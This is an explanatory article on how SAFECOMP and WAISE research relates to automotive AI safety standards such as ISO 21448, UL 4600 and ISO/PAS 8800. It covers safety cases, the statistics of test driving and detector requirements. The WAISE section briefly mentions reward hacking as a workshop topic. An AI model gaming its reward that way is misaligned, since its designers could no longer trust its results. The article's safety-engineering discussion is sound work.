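# SAFECOMP and WAISE research and the safety standards for AI in road vehicles

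## Background: the conference, the standards and the people who work on both

SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, is a yearly meeting of academics and engineers who work on computers whose failures can injure people, such as those in cars, trains, aircraft, medical devices and factories. WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, is one of the workshops held at the start of the conference week and covers the same problem for systems that contain AI. Some of the people who publish there also write the standards that carmakers use to argue that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads when part of its behaviour comes from machine learning, which uses training on data instead of hand-written rules.

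The research and the standards share several concepts, and the European Union's AI Act overlaps with both. This overlap is weaker evidence that the research shaped the rules than it may seem, because the field is small and people in it read one another's work and draw on the same older ideas.

### SAFECOMP and WAISE

EWICS TC7, a technical committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems, founded SAFECOMP in 1979 and was still supporting it four decades later, according to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018). The host changes each year. The 44th edition, at KTH in Stockholm, had around 200 participants from more than 20 countries (KTH, 2025). The 45th took place in Valencia from 22 to 25 September 2026, and ITACA Institute's *ITACA researchers organise SafeComp 2026* describes a single-track format, in which everyone attends the same talks.

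The main conference is fairly selective. In 2018 at least three people reviewed each of the 63 papers submitted, and the programme committee accepted 20. Sandro Bologna, one of the founders, recalled on a mailing list that the original idea was to bring industry and academia together to work on real problems, but wrote that academics had since become predominant in the programme committee (Bologna 2016, in *CFP*). The 2018 committee largely fits his description, though Siemens, Intel, Thales and Volvo Cars all had people on it. Talks at the conference regularly cover standards. The programme published by SafeComp (2026) includes a survey of how the Japanese car industry has adopted safety standards and a position paper on the United Nations regulation for automated driving.

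WAISE is much younger. It first met on 18 September 2018 in Västerås, Sweden, and has met every year since. The ninth edition was on 22 September 2026, the day before the main conference began. The first organisers came from the French research institute CEA LIST, the technology company Atos and the universities of York and Bath. Faria (2018), in *WAISE 2018*, forwarded their call for papers to a safety engineers' mailing list. The call covered an unusually wide range of topics, from reward hacking (when a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend) to safety standards and certification. The steering committee was similarly varied, and included Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on aligning AI with human values, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University. At the first workshop, Koopman gave the keynote, on autonomous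 vehicles, and two of the six sessions dealt with automated driving.

Springer publishes the workshop papers in its Lecture Notes in Computer Science series, separately from the main conference papers. In 2026, SafeComp asked for full workshop papers of 6 to 12 pages and required at least three independent reviewers for each. Acceptance standards are deliberately lower than for the main conference. Erwin Schoitsch, the workshop chair in 2018, explained in that year's programme that the workshops encouraged work in progress and "potentially controversial topics", and they accepted 49 of 73 papers. A WAISE paper is therefore best read as a proposal that has been reviewed but not endorsed as settled practice. It is useful to a standards committee because it can appear while the committee is still arguing over the same point.

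### What a standard is, and what force it has

The rules in question come from three places, and they do not bind anyone to the same degree.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works through national standards bodies. Experts draft a text in a working group, a "mirror committee" in each participating country settles the national position, and the countries vote. A full International Standard needs two thirds of the votes in the responsible committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A publicly available specification, or PAS, needs only a simple majority and appears sooner, but after six years at most ISO has to turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. ISO 21448 was published as a PAS in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

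Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, is an American non-profit that writes standards under the auspices of the American National Standards Institute. UL Standards & Engagement's *Understanding the Standards Development Process* describes a procedure in which anyone can submit a proposal, stakeholders can comment, and a technical committee votes. The committee for UL 4600, the standard on self-driving vehicles, had 31 members. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* lists among their employers the self-driving developers Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, the carmaker Nissan, an insurer, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation. The members voted after hundreds of comments had come in. The word "consensus" in "consensus standard" refers to this procedure, not to unanimous agreement on every clause.

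ISO and UL cannot force companies to follow their standards. A manufacturer that ignores them breaks no law, although its customers may require a standard in their contracts and a court may treat it as the state of the art. UL 4600 is lenient even for a voluntary standard. A company that follows it needs an independent assessor, but the assessor can be one of its own employees, and the company receives no certificate. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk.

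An EU regulation is a law that the European Parliament and the Council adopt. It applies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine those who break it.

| Document | Kind | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | International Standard | 2011; second edition 2018 | Functional safety: danger from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction |
| ISO 21448 | International Standard | 2022 | Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF): danger from a function that works as built but is not good enough, or that people foreseeably misuse |
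| UL 4600 | UL consensus standard | April 2020; third edition March 2023 | The safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for vehicles that drive without human supervision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | December 2024 | AI systems in road vehicles |
| AI Act | EU regulation | In force since August 2024 | AI systems in general, with most duties on those it classes as high-risk |

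The four standards fit together better than their separate origins suggest. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella standard that leaves the roles of the others unchanged, and UL's *Intent and key principles* confirms that a company may use ISO 26262 alongside it but does not have to. ISO/PAS 8800 depends more heavily on the earlier ISO standards. Ramesh's *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards*, a set of slides from General Motors' research department about a working draft, explains that the draft left malfunctions to ISO 26262 and extended the concepts of ISO 21448 to cover the limits of an AI function's performance.

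### Functional safety: a sensor that breaks

ISO 26262, the oldest of the five documents, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The other four are easiest to understand as covering what it leaves out.

Some cars brake automatically when a forward radar reports an obstacle. If water gets into the radar's housing, the radar might report an object ten metres away when the motorway ahead is clear. The car would then brake hard, and the lorry behind would run into it. The cause would be a broken part, not a flaw in the idea of automatic braking.

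ISO 26262 requires engineers to anticipate this accident. They name the hazard, here unwanted hard braking at speed, and rate how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the least demanding to D for the most. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The engineers then set a safety goal, that the car must not brake hard without cause, and derive technical requirements from it. For example, the radar might have to test itself continuously, and a second sensor might have to confirm the obstacle before the car brakes at full force. If the two sensors disagree, the system might have to switch the function off and warn the driver within a fixed fraction of a second.

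Engineers can calculate a rate for random hardware failures, like that of the wet radar. At level D, the target is for such failures to violate the safety goal less than once in a hundred million hours of operation. A programming mistake has no such rate, because it is in every car from the first day. So the standard regulates how people develop software, with reviews, tests and documentation that get stricter as the level rises.

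Functional safety assumes that someone can specify the correct behaviour and recognise departures from it. This is often difficult for an ML component, the part of a vehicle system whose behaviour comes from data. An object detector can miss a pedestrian even when every circuit works and the code runs as written. Ramesh, writing from inside a carmaker, notes that the functional safety process assumes traditional software development and verification, but machine learning comes with "hardly any requirements" and relies on training and test data that the process does not cover. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 exist largely because of this gap.

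### Three ways to connect a paper to a rule

If a WAISE paper and a standard contain the same idea, at least three kinds of evidence could connect them, and some are much stronger than others.

The same person may have worked on both a paper and a standard. This link is the easiest to document, and it proves that someone who helped draft the standard knew the idea. It does not prove that the committee adopted the idea, since each drafter is one of many and others vote on the result. It also does not show whether the idea came from the paper or the standard, since an engineer may carry an idea from a paper into a standard or write the paper to explain a standard that is already half finished.

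The document may cite the research, which is firmer evidence that the drafters knew the work and thought it worth reading. A citation shows more if it supports a requirement that a company must meet than if it appears in a bibliography or in an example in an informative annex, which nobody has to follow. The lack of a citation proves little, because standards cite few sources and often adopt a method without naming its source.

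A paper and a standard may also simply use a similar idea. Similarity alone, however striking, is weak evidence of influence, because both may have drawn on something older. Safety cases, for example, were in use before WAISE began, so finding them in both a WAISE paper and a car standard does not show that the paper inspired the standard. Koopman himself, in the Mobility Engineering report, compares UL 4600's approach to standards for medical devices such as infusion pumps.

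### The people who did both

Koopman's work on both the conference and the standards is the best documented. He presented a paper on automotive safety practices at SAFECOMP 2018, in the same week as his WAISE keynote, and he led the drafting of UL 4600. Mobility Engineering calls him the standard's lead technical contributor, and Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a committee of the US Congress that he was its primary author. His own list of frequently asked questions calls him only "a principal contributor" with a vote on the panel. These descriptions are compatible, because he wrote more of the text than anyone else but had one of the 31 votes on whether to publish it.

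Koopman worked with Uma Ferrell, Frank Fratrik and Michael Wagner. Ferrell, an aviation certification expert at the American research organisation MITRE, gave a keynote at SAFECOMP 2018. Fratrik and Wagner worked at Edge Case Research, the safety company where Koopman was chief technology officer and Wagner chief executive. All four co-wrote *A Safety Standard Approach for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues, 2019), the WAISE paper that set out the approach behind the draft. Ferrell and Fratrik built the draft with Koopman, according to Manchenton's profile *Uma Ferrell*, published by MITRE. Wagner's documented work on the project was earlier, at its start.

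Accounts differ on when UL 4600 began. Manchenton writes that it "was conceived" at SafeComp 2018, which took place in September. Mobility Engineering dates the origin to 26 April 2018, when Wagner spoke at a UL event about the state of self-driving development, a month after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. After the talk Deborah Prince, who managed standards at UL, began to discuss a possible standard with him. The two accounts can both be true. UL's interest seems to go back to April, and two of the standard's authors, Ferrell and Koopman, met again at the conference in September and agreed to write something together. Manchenton also reports that UL 4600 was recognized as a national standard a year and three months after the writing began. Recognition came in April 2020, so the writing would have started around the turn of 2019.

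The standard also had a commercial side. Edge Case Research was UL's partner in developing it, and in *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy*, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) told a mining-safety audience on the company's behalf that developers need products to collect the evidence for a safety case. Its authors therefore had more than scholarly motives for putting the safety case at the centre of the standard, though that is no reason to think the standard is bad.

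Simon Burton holds the corresponding position on the ISO side. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023), he spent 20 years in the car industry, most recently as director of vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, before joining the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich in September 2020. At SAFECOMP 2018, he, Lydia Gauerhof and Peter Munk presented a paper on how to structure the validation targets of a machine-learning function in automated driving. By July 2024 he held a chair at York, and in the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024) he described himself as convenor of the ISO working group on safety and AI for road vehicles and project lead for ISO/PAS 8800. The group is Working Group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the formal title of ISO/PAS 8800. A convenor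 chairs the experts and steers them towards a text they can agree on, so Burton's influence was probably large, but his role doesn't show that he wrote any particular clause. His 2018 paper could have influenced the specification, which came out six years later, whereas Koopman and his colleagues published their paper when their draft already existed.

Richard Hawkins, a researcher at York, co-chaired the 2018 ASSURE workshop at SAFECOMP. The workshop is about assurance cases, which are structured arguments related to safety cases. This role puts him close to the centre of the research, though it does not by itself mean he helped write a standard.

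Carmakers also take part in both the conference and the standards, mostly through different people. Nissan had a seat on the UL 4600 panel, and Ramesh lists ISO/PAS 8800 among the drafts he was taking part in while at General Motors. At SAFECOMP 2018, a Volvo engineer was on the programme committee and Renault sent a panellist to one of the workshops. This is evidence that the industry follows the research while it negotiates the rules, though the connection is looser than that of Koopman and Burton, who each work on both.

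## Functional insufficiency and the safety case: ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 26262 covers parts and programs that depart from their design, while ISO 21448 covers accidents in which everything works as designed. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car driving towards a low sun. The camera works properly, and the object detector, a neural network trained to find people in the camera's images, runs without a programming error. But glare has washed out the pedestrian's outline, so the detector misses the pedestrian and the car does not brake.

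Even with a new camera of the same model, the car would fail to detect the next pedestrian too. A new camera would have solved the problem if the cause had been a malfunction, such as a cracked lens.

ISO (2022) uses the term functional insufficiency for a weakness that replacing a part does not fix. It can be a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of the technology, or an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or mistake in what the developers specified. A triggering condition is the specific condition in a driving scenario that activates the weakness and leads to a hazardous reaction. Here the functional insufficiency is the poor performance of the camera and detector in glare, and the triggering condition is a low sun behind a pedestrian. The weakness is present even on overcast days, when it does no harm. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*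 (2021) lists sunlight blinding a camera among the typical limitations of this kind, along with radar "ghosts", which are echoes from objects that are not there.

*What's Really Different with AI* (2025) analyses a different case, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The mistake is in the specification, which omits the fact that hidden areas can contain people. The triggering condition is a person in such an area. A better sensor would not help much, because no camera can see through the van. The developers have to add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and specify how the car should drive past them.

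In ISO's model of cause and effect, the triggering condition leads to a wrong output from one part, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. If the camera is the only sensor used to detect pedestrians, its weakness is enough to cause the accident, but if a radar is used too, both have to miss. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, object that this model has no adequate way to describe errors over time. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one image but finds them in the next, the vehicle loses a fraction of a second and can make up for it by braking harder, whereas a long run of misses causes a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose specifying which sequences of errors are dangerous, which is more informative about an ML component than a single accuracy figure.

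The boundary with ISO 26262 is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but separates them because they need different countermeasures. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a mistake that this separation invites. When a function gets no safety integrity level under ISO 26262, some engineers conclude that it needs no further safety analysis. The researchers examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software misclassifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. Under ISO 26262, they assigned the feature no integrity level because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they found that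 severe injuries were possible, so the remaining risk had to be estimated. They simply assumed that this risk was too high, so the example shows that the two analyses can reach different conclusions, but not how dangerous such features are.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously.

| Area | Scenarios | Task for the developers |
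|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Confirm that they stay that way |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Assess the risk and change the function until it is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for them, and show that the risk from those still undiscovered is low enough |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | None directly, though the search will turn some of them up |

The low-sun problem belongs to area 3 until somebody notices it. If a test drive reveals the problem, it moves to area 2, and a better camera or more training images may then move it to area 1. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. One common and deadly scenario in area 3 can matter more than thousands of rare ones.

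Developers first describe the function and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is supposed to work. They identify hazards and set acceptance criteria, which state how much risk is tolerable. Unless a hazard is harmless or easy to control, they look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind it. If the risk is too high, they modify the function and repeat the analysis. To deal with low sun, they might add a radar, switch the function off in strong glare or hand control back to the driver. Then they test the known scenarios, search for unknown ones and decide whether to release the vehicle. The 2022 edition added a clause on what happens after release, so the manufacturer now has to plan in advance how it will monitor cars in the field.

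The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO is working on a revision to replace it. The project started on 14 October 2025, according to the entry for ISO's working group in the German standards catalogue. On 3 July 2026, ISO registered the start of a study on a working draft, an early stage. The published scope has not changed, so it does not indicate any new requirements for machine learning.

### What ISO 21448 contains on machine learning

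According to the introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), poor perception and lack of robustness matter particularly in machine learning, and the standard covers the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. Its dedicated guidance on machine learning is in an informative annex, D.2, titled "Implications for Machine Learning" according to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023).

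The 2019 version had an annex on "off-line training", meaning training done before the car is on the road. It recommended that developers follow safety standards when they collect data and train a model, and that they reduce bias and distortion in the data. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) found no more specific advice on data collection in it. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) also criticized the standard, saying that it treated ML models as black boxes and suggested making them more accurate and robust, which is difficult to do.

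ISO's bibliography for the 2022 edition lists *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Synthetic Data*, a WAISE 2019 paper by Phan, Khan, Salay and Czarnecki. The paper appears among works on the uncertainty and explainability of neural networks, just before a group on communication between vehicles. Annex D.4 covers vehicle communication, so the drafters probably cited the paper in D.2. The citation is modest evidence that WAISE influenced the standard. Czarnecki was evidently not satisfied with the result, as he and Kuwajima later criticised the standard's treatment of AI errors.

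### Why test driving cannot settle the matter

Area 3 is the hardest to deal with because nobody can list what is in it. ISO's example of an acceptance criterion is one accident per X km, with X derived from traffic statistics. The developer also needs a validation target, which is a test result that would show the car meets the criterion. The most obvious target is a long drive without an accident.

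Suppose accidents happen independently, at a constant average rate of one per N km. The probability of driving D km without an accident is then e^(−D/N). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per N km, D must be long enough that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without an accident. Setting e^(−D/N) = 0.05 gives D = N × ln 20, or about 3N.

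Suppose N is 100 million km, a figure assumed here only for illustration. The cars then have to cover 300 million km without an accident, which would take a hundred test cars 30 years at 100,000 km a year each. If one accident happens along the way, the required distance rises to about 474 million km. The result also applies only to the software version tested. After engineers retrain the detector, they have to start again or find some other argument that the new version is at least as safe.

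Counting hazardous behaviour instead of accidents shortens the test distance needed. If only one missed pedestrian in a hundred leads to a collision, the tolerable rate of misses is a hundred times that of collisions, and 3 million km without a miss would be enough. This works only if misses are no more common in the situations where they do the most harm. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence between how often misses occur and how much harm they do. For example, the winter sun is low around the time children walk home from school, so glare may blind the camera when more pedestrians are on the road.

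The test kilometres also have to resemble the roads where customers will drive. Three hundred million km in Arizona would be weak evidence about driving in Hamburg in December. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' cars can supply representative data on how often scenarios occur. Simulation is cheaper and can vary scenarios at random, but somebody has to show that the simulator is realistic. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) proposed basing the decision to deploy on testing together with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. A safety case can combine these different kinds of evidence in one argument.

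### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces UL 4600's definition to Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard.

The argument starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. The top claim might be that the car in the example avoids pedestrians when the sun is low. The claims beneath it might be that the radar detects people the camera misses and that the car slows down in strong glare. Track tests could support the first of these and simulation the second. The argument would also need reasons to believe that these two claims are enough, and in particular that the radar and the camera won't miss the same person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete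 example for an ML component that detects pedestrians in an emergency braking system.

The safety case in ISO 26262 has to show only functional safety. Koopman and Widen describe a much wider scope in UL 4600, where a loss can include damage to property or the environment and harm to animals, as well as injuries to people. UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas carmakers usually judge each hazard separately. The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 is narrower still, covering only the AI system.

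### From the WAISE paper to UL 4600

In their WAISE 2019 paper, Koopman, Ferrell, Fratrik and Wagner proposed a standard that would define what a safety case must cover and leave the vehicle's design to its developers. They expected early safety cases to be incomplete, so experience had to inform revisions to both the safety case and the standard. An external assessment process had to capture the lessons and make the work transparent. Since the UL 4600 draft already existed, the paper is better read as an explanation of that draft than as its source.

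UL 4600 implements the coverage requirement with long lists of prompts, which are topics that the safety case must address unless the developers can explain why they do not apply to their vehicle. The lists in UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) were written with light road vehicles in mind, though many of the prompts also suit other machines. The prompts help uncover unknown scenarios in a different way than test driving does, because a team that has never thought about glare can benefit from the experience of people who have.

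UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators for feedback, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For example, a safety case might assume that the detector loses sight of a pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one in 10,000 encounters. Developers can count these lapses in the field. If the lapses are more frequent than that, the claim is false, and developers may find out before anyone gets hurt.

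UL 4600 is less strict about assessment than the paper, because it accepts an assessor from inside the company. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the company does not have to show the technical content of its safety case to the public or any third party.

UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so each safety case must define what "safe" means for its vehicle. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low but not zero loss rate. This flexibility is understandable in a young industry without an agreed baseline, but it means that two companies can both conform to the standard while accepting quite different risks.

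UL published the second edition of UL 4600 on 15 March 2022, revising the requirements for the safety case. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL (2023). It was still the latest edition in June 2026, although Koopman had expected an update every year or two.

### A persuasive argument can still be wrong

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to sell the vehicle, and they can easily find evidence for a conclusion they already believe. Engineers sometimes construct the argument to document decisions they have already made, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Warwick and the self-driving developer Wayve. The usual diagrams show how claims connect but give little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

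Honest authors can also overlook a hazard when they write a safety case. Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them underneath. A sound safety case for avoiding collisions could still have omitted the risk of dragging someone after a collision.

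Independent assessment is a weaker safeguard than the term suggests. According to Koopman's answers, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. An auditor would probably notice that the low-sun claim has no evidence, but might well miss that the radar tests used only adult-sized dummies.

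Field feedback is harder to dismiss, because crashes and near misses do not depend on what the authors believe. A fleet of 100,000 customer cars, each driving 10,000 km a year, would cover the 300 million km from the earlier example in under four months, but the public would then be taking part in the test. Safety performance indicators reduce this problem if they count frequent warning signs that really precede the rare accidents. Accident reports can help in choosing which signs to count. SafeComp's *Program at-a-Glance* (2026) includes a paper by Rohlinger, Ratiu, Carlan and Wagner on extracting "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail, from accident and incident reports.

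Some researchers try to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. At the SAFECOMP 2024 workshops, Herd, Zacchi and Burton applied subjective logic, a form of probability that separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. Each claim gets degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. In a common version, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give a belief of r/(r+s+2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r+s+2). Eight successful tests and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 98 successful tests and no failures, the values are 0.98 and 0.02, although the pass rate is 100% in both cases. Further rules combine the values for the smaller claims into values for the top claim.

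Burton was also leading the ISO/PAS 8800 project, but the specification appeared only about three months later, so the paper had little time to influence it. The method also cannot correct for badly chosen tests. If all 98 tests took place under cloud, the high belief provides very little support for a claim about low sun.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that requires safety case developers to look for defeaters and either answer them or openly accept them as remaining risk. This counteracts the temptation to collect only favourable evidence. Chen and colleagues, who use the method, still list confidence measurement and confirmation bias among its unsolved problems. Bloomfield and Rushby's SAFECOMP 2026 paper, *Probabilistic Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, addresses confidence measurement.

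A little doubt about a safety argument can greatly increase the expected accident rate. If an argument depends on ten claims all being true and each is 99% certain, the argument may be only 90% certain. If the car has one accident per 100 million km when the argument is right and one per million km when it is wrong, the expected rate is about one per 9 million km. That is eleven times the rate claimed in the safety case, and over 90% of the expected accidents come from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

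Reich and Sorokos addressed this kind of overconfidence in a position paper at the same conference, *False Confidence in Residual-Risk Estimates*. In its subtitle, they call for safety cases to include arguments about the credibility of the verification and validation behind each claim. For the car in low sun, a simulation with few missed pedestrians would then count only if the developers also had evidence that simulated glare affects the virtual camera the way real glare affects a real one.

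## AI safety requirements and their evidence: ISO/PAS 8800

A safety case for a car that must avoid pedestrians in low sun depends on claims about the object detector, such as how often it may miss a person and at what distance. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little specific guidance on such claims. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, requires developers to turn them into AI safety requirements, which are testable conditions the AI system must meet, and to collect evidence for each one.

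### What the specification adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and rules for data, testing and monitoring after release.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers more kinds of function than ISO 21448, which applies to functions that rely on sensors and algorithms to interpret the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. Such a controller can still be dangerous. For example, if it has learned a poor response to an unusual combination of temperature and engine speed, the car might surge forward even though every part works.

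*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar case, an AI model that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, and in the worst case the battery releases gas into the passenger compartment. The paper applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. A simple monitor without AI checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate, and ISO 26262 is enough for that part. The monitor cannot catch every wrong estimate, so the model has its own safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800.

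ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers of the encompassing system, the vehicle system that contains the AI. They pass safety requirements to the AI developers, who refine them. Abbaspour and colleagues list the other inputs to this refinement, which include the conditions the AI will face, analyses of its weaknesses and problems discovered on the road. The developers must also report the AI's limitations to the vehicle engineers. If a detector meets its requirements only in clear weather, for example, the engineers can add a radar or restrict where the function works.

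The specification sets no general limit on how often an AI system may be wrong because, according to ISO, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. For example, a tolerable rate of missed stop signs would not help a battery engineer. Each project therefore needs its own assurance argument for the AI system. As with UL 4600, the drawback is that companies choose their own thresholds.

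### From root cause to hazard

In the low-sun example, the root cause might be that the training data contained few pedestrians against a bright sky. The detector therefore performs poorly in glare. The AI error is that it misses a pedestrian, and the car may then fail to brake.

Burton (2022) described a chain of this kind in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, while work on ISO/PAS 8800 was under way. He expressed the safety requirement as a contract in which, for every input i, the system's output must satisfy the guarantees G(i) if the assumptions A(i) hold. For example, an assumption might be that a pedestrian is within 50 m and at least half visible, and the guarantee might be that the system reports the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

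Nobody can check every possible input, so Burton replaces certainty with a probability. Among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the share that also satisfies the guarantees must reach a set minimum, with each input weighted by how often it occurs on the road. These weights are hard to know, and wrong ones can badly distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in low sun and 0.1% otherwise, and 1% of encounters happen in low sun. The true miss rate is about 0.2%. A test set without low-sun images would give an estimate of 0.1%, and one with half its images in low sun would give about 5%.

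Burton therefore combines four kinds of evidence: measured failure rates, tests for particular weaknesses, safeguards that catch errors during driving, and design measures such as better training data. He expects that one kind alone will usually not be enough.

Burton proposed in his paper that ISO/PAS 8800 refer to a causal model, and he later led the project. According to ISO's introduction, the specification includes a causal model from which developers derive requirements and risk reduction measures. It also has clauses on a "cause-and-effect chain", "root cause classes" and "categories of evidence".

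The standard's model may be Burton's own, but this is only an inference, and the clause headings do not establish that the standard's categories of evidence are his four. Skoglund and colleagues trace AI errors to the safety requirements, the data or the design of the model. Burton's chain also starts from data and model design, but he largely set aside mistakes in the requirements. He adapted his model from a 2004 account of how faults become errors and then failures. ISO 21448 already had a chain from triggering condition to hazardous behaviour, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima analysed, so a committee extending that standard could have reached a similar model without drawing on Burton's work.

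Burton's earlier SAFECOMP papers contributed more to the contract than to the causal chain. In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommended using contracts to specify ML safety requirements. In a 2019 paper, Burton and co-authors including Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli of York expressed the contract as a formula. The causal model first appeared, informally, in a book chapter.

### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

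Hawkins (2025) wrote *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* for the British standards body BSI, on whose mirror committee he sits. It applies the specification to a camera-based traffic sign detector. The vehicle's safety analysis first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and three requirements on the detector follow.

| Requirement | Danger it addresses |
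|---|---|
| Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames in which it is within 80 m | The car drives through a junction without stopping |
| Where there is no stop sign, report none in more than 99% of frames (the likeliest reading of the text) | The car stops without cause and another hits it from behind |
| Place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position | The car brakes for a sign that applies to another road |

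Hawkins translates these into one target that developers can use in training and testing, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The detector draws a box around each sign it finds. Developers divide the area this box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. The detector's box counts as correct if this ratio, called intersection over union, is above a chosen limit, often 0.5.

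Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs it finds. If developers accept boxes with lower confidence scores, the detector finds more of the real signs but usually produces more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. mAP is the mean of average precision over the types of sign, and a perfect detector has an mAP of 1.

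Hawkins sets the target for stop signs specifically. This matters because a detector that scored zero on stop signs and 0.95 on every other type would still have a mean of 0.93 across all 43 types of sign.

The target guarantees less about position. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box. If a sign is at 43 m but its box would fit one at 40 m, the intersection over union is about 0.87. That is a very good match, but the car's distance estimate is off by 3 m. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must calculate real distances from the video to justify the 0.90.

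### What 95% of frames can hide

A car approaching a stop sign at a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers the last 80 m in four seconds. At 25 frames a second, its camera takes 100 frames in that time.

Suppose two stop-sign detectors are tested on 20 signs, with 100 frames from the car's approach to each sign. Both detect the sign in 95% of the 2,000 frames. The first misses five scattered frames on every approach, which is harmless because the car's tracking software can bridge the gaps. The second detects 19 of the signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth, so the car drives through one junction in twenty without stopping.

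A detector that detects some signs late can also pass. At a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 13 m, or about 17 frames. A detector that missed only the first 17 frames for one sign in four would score almost 96%, but the car would have to brake harder than is comfortable at a quarter of its stop signs.

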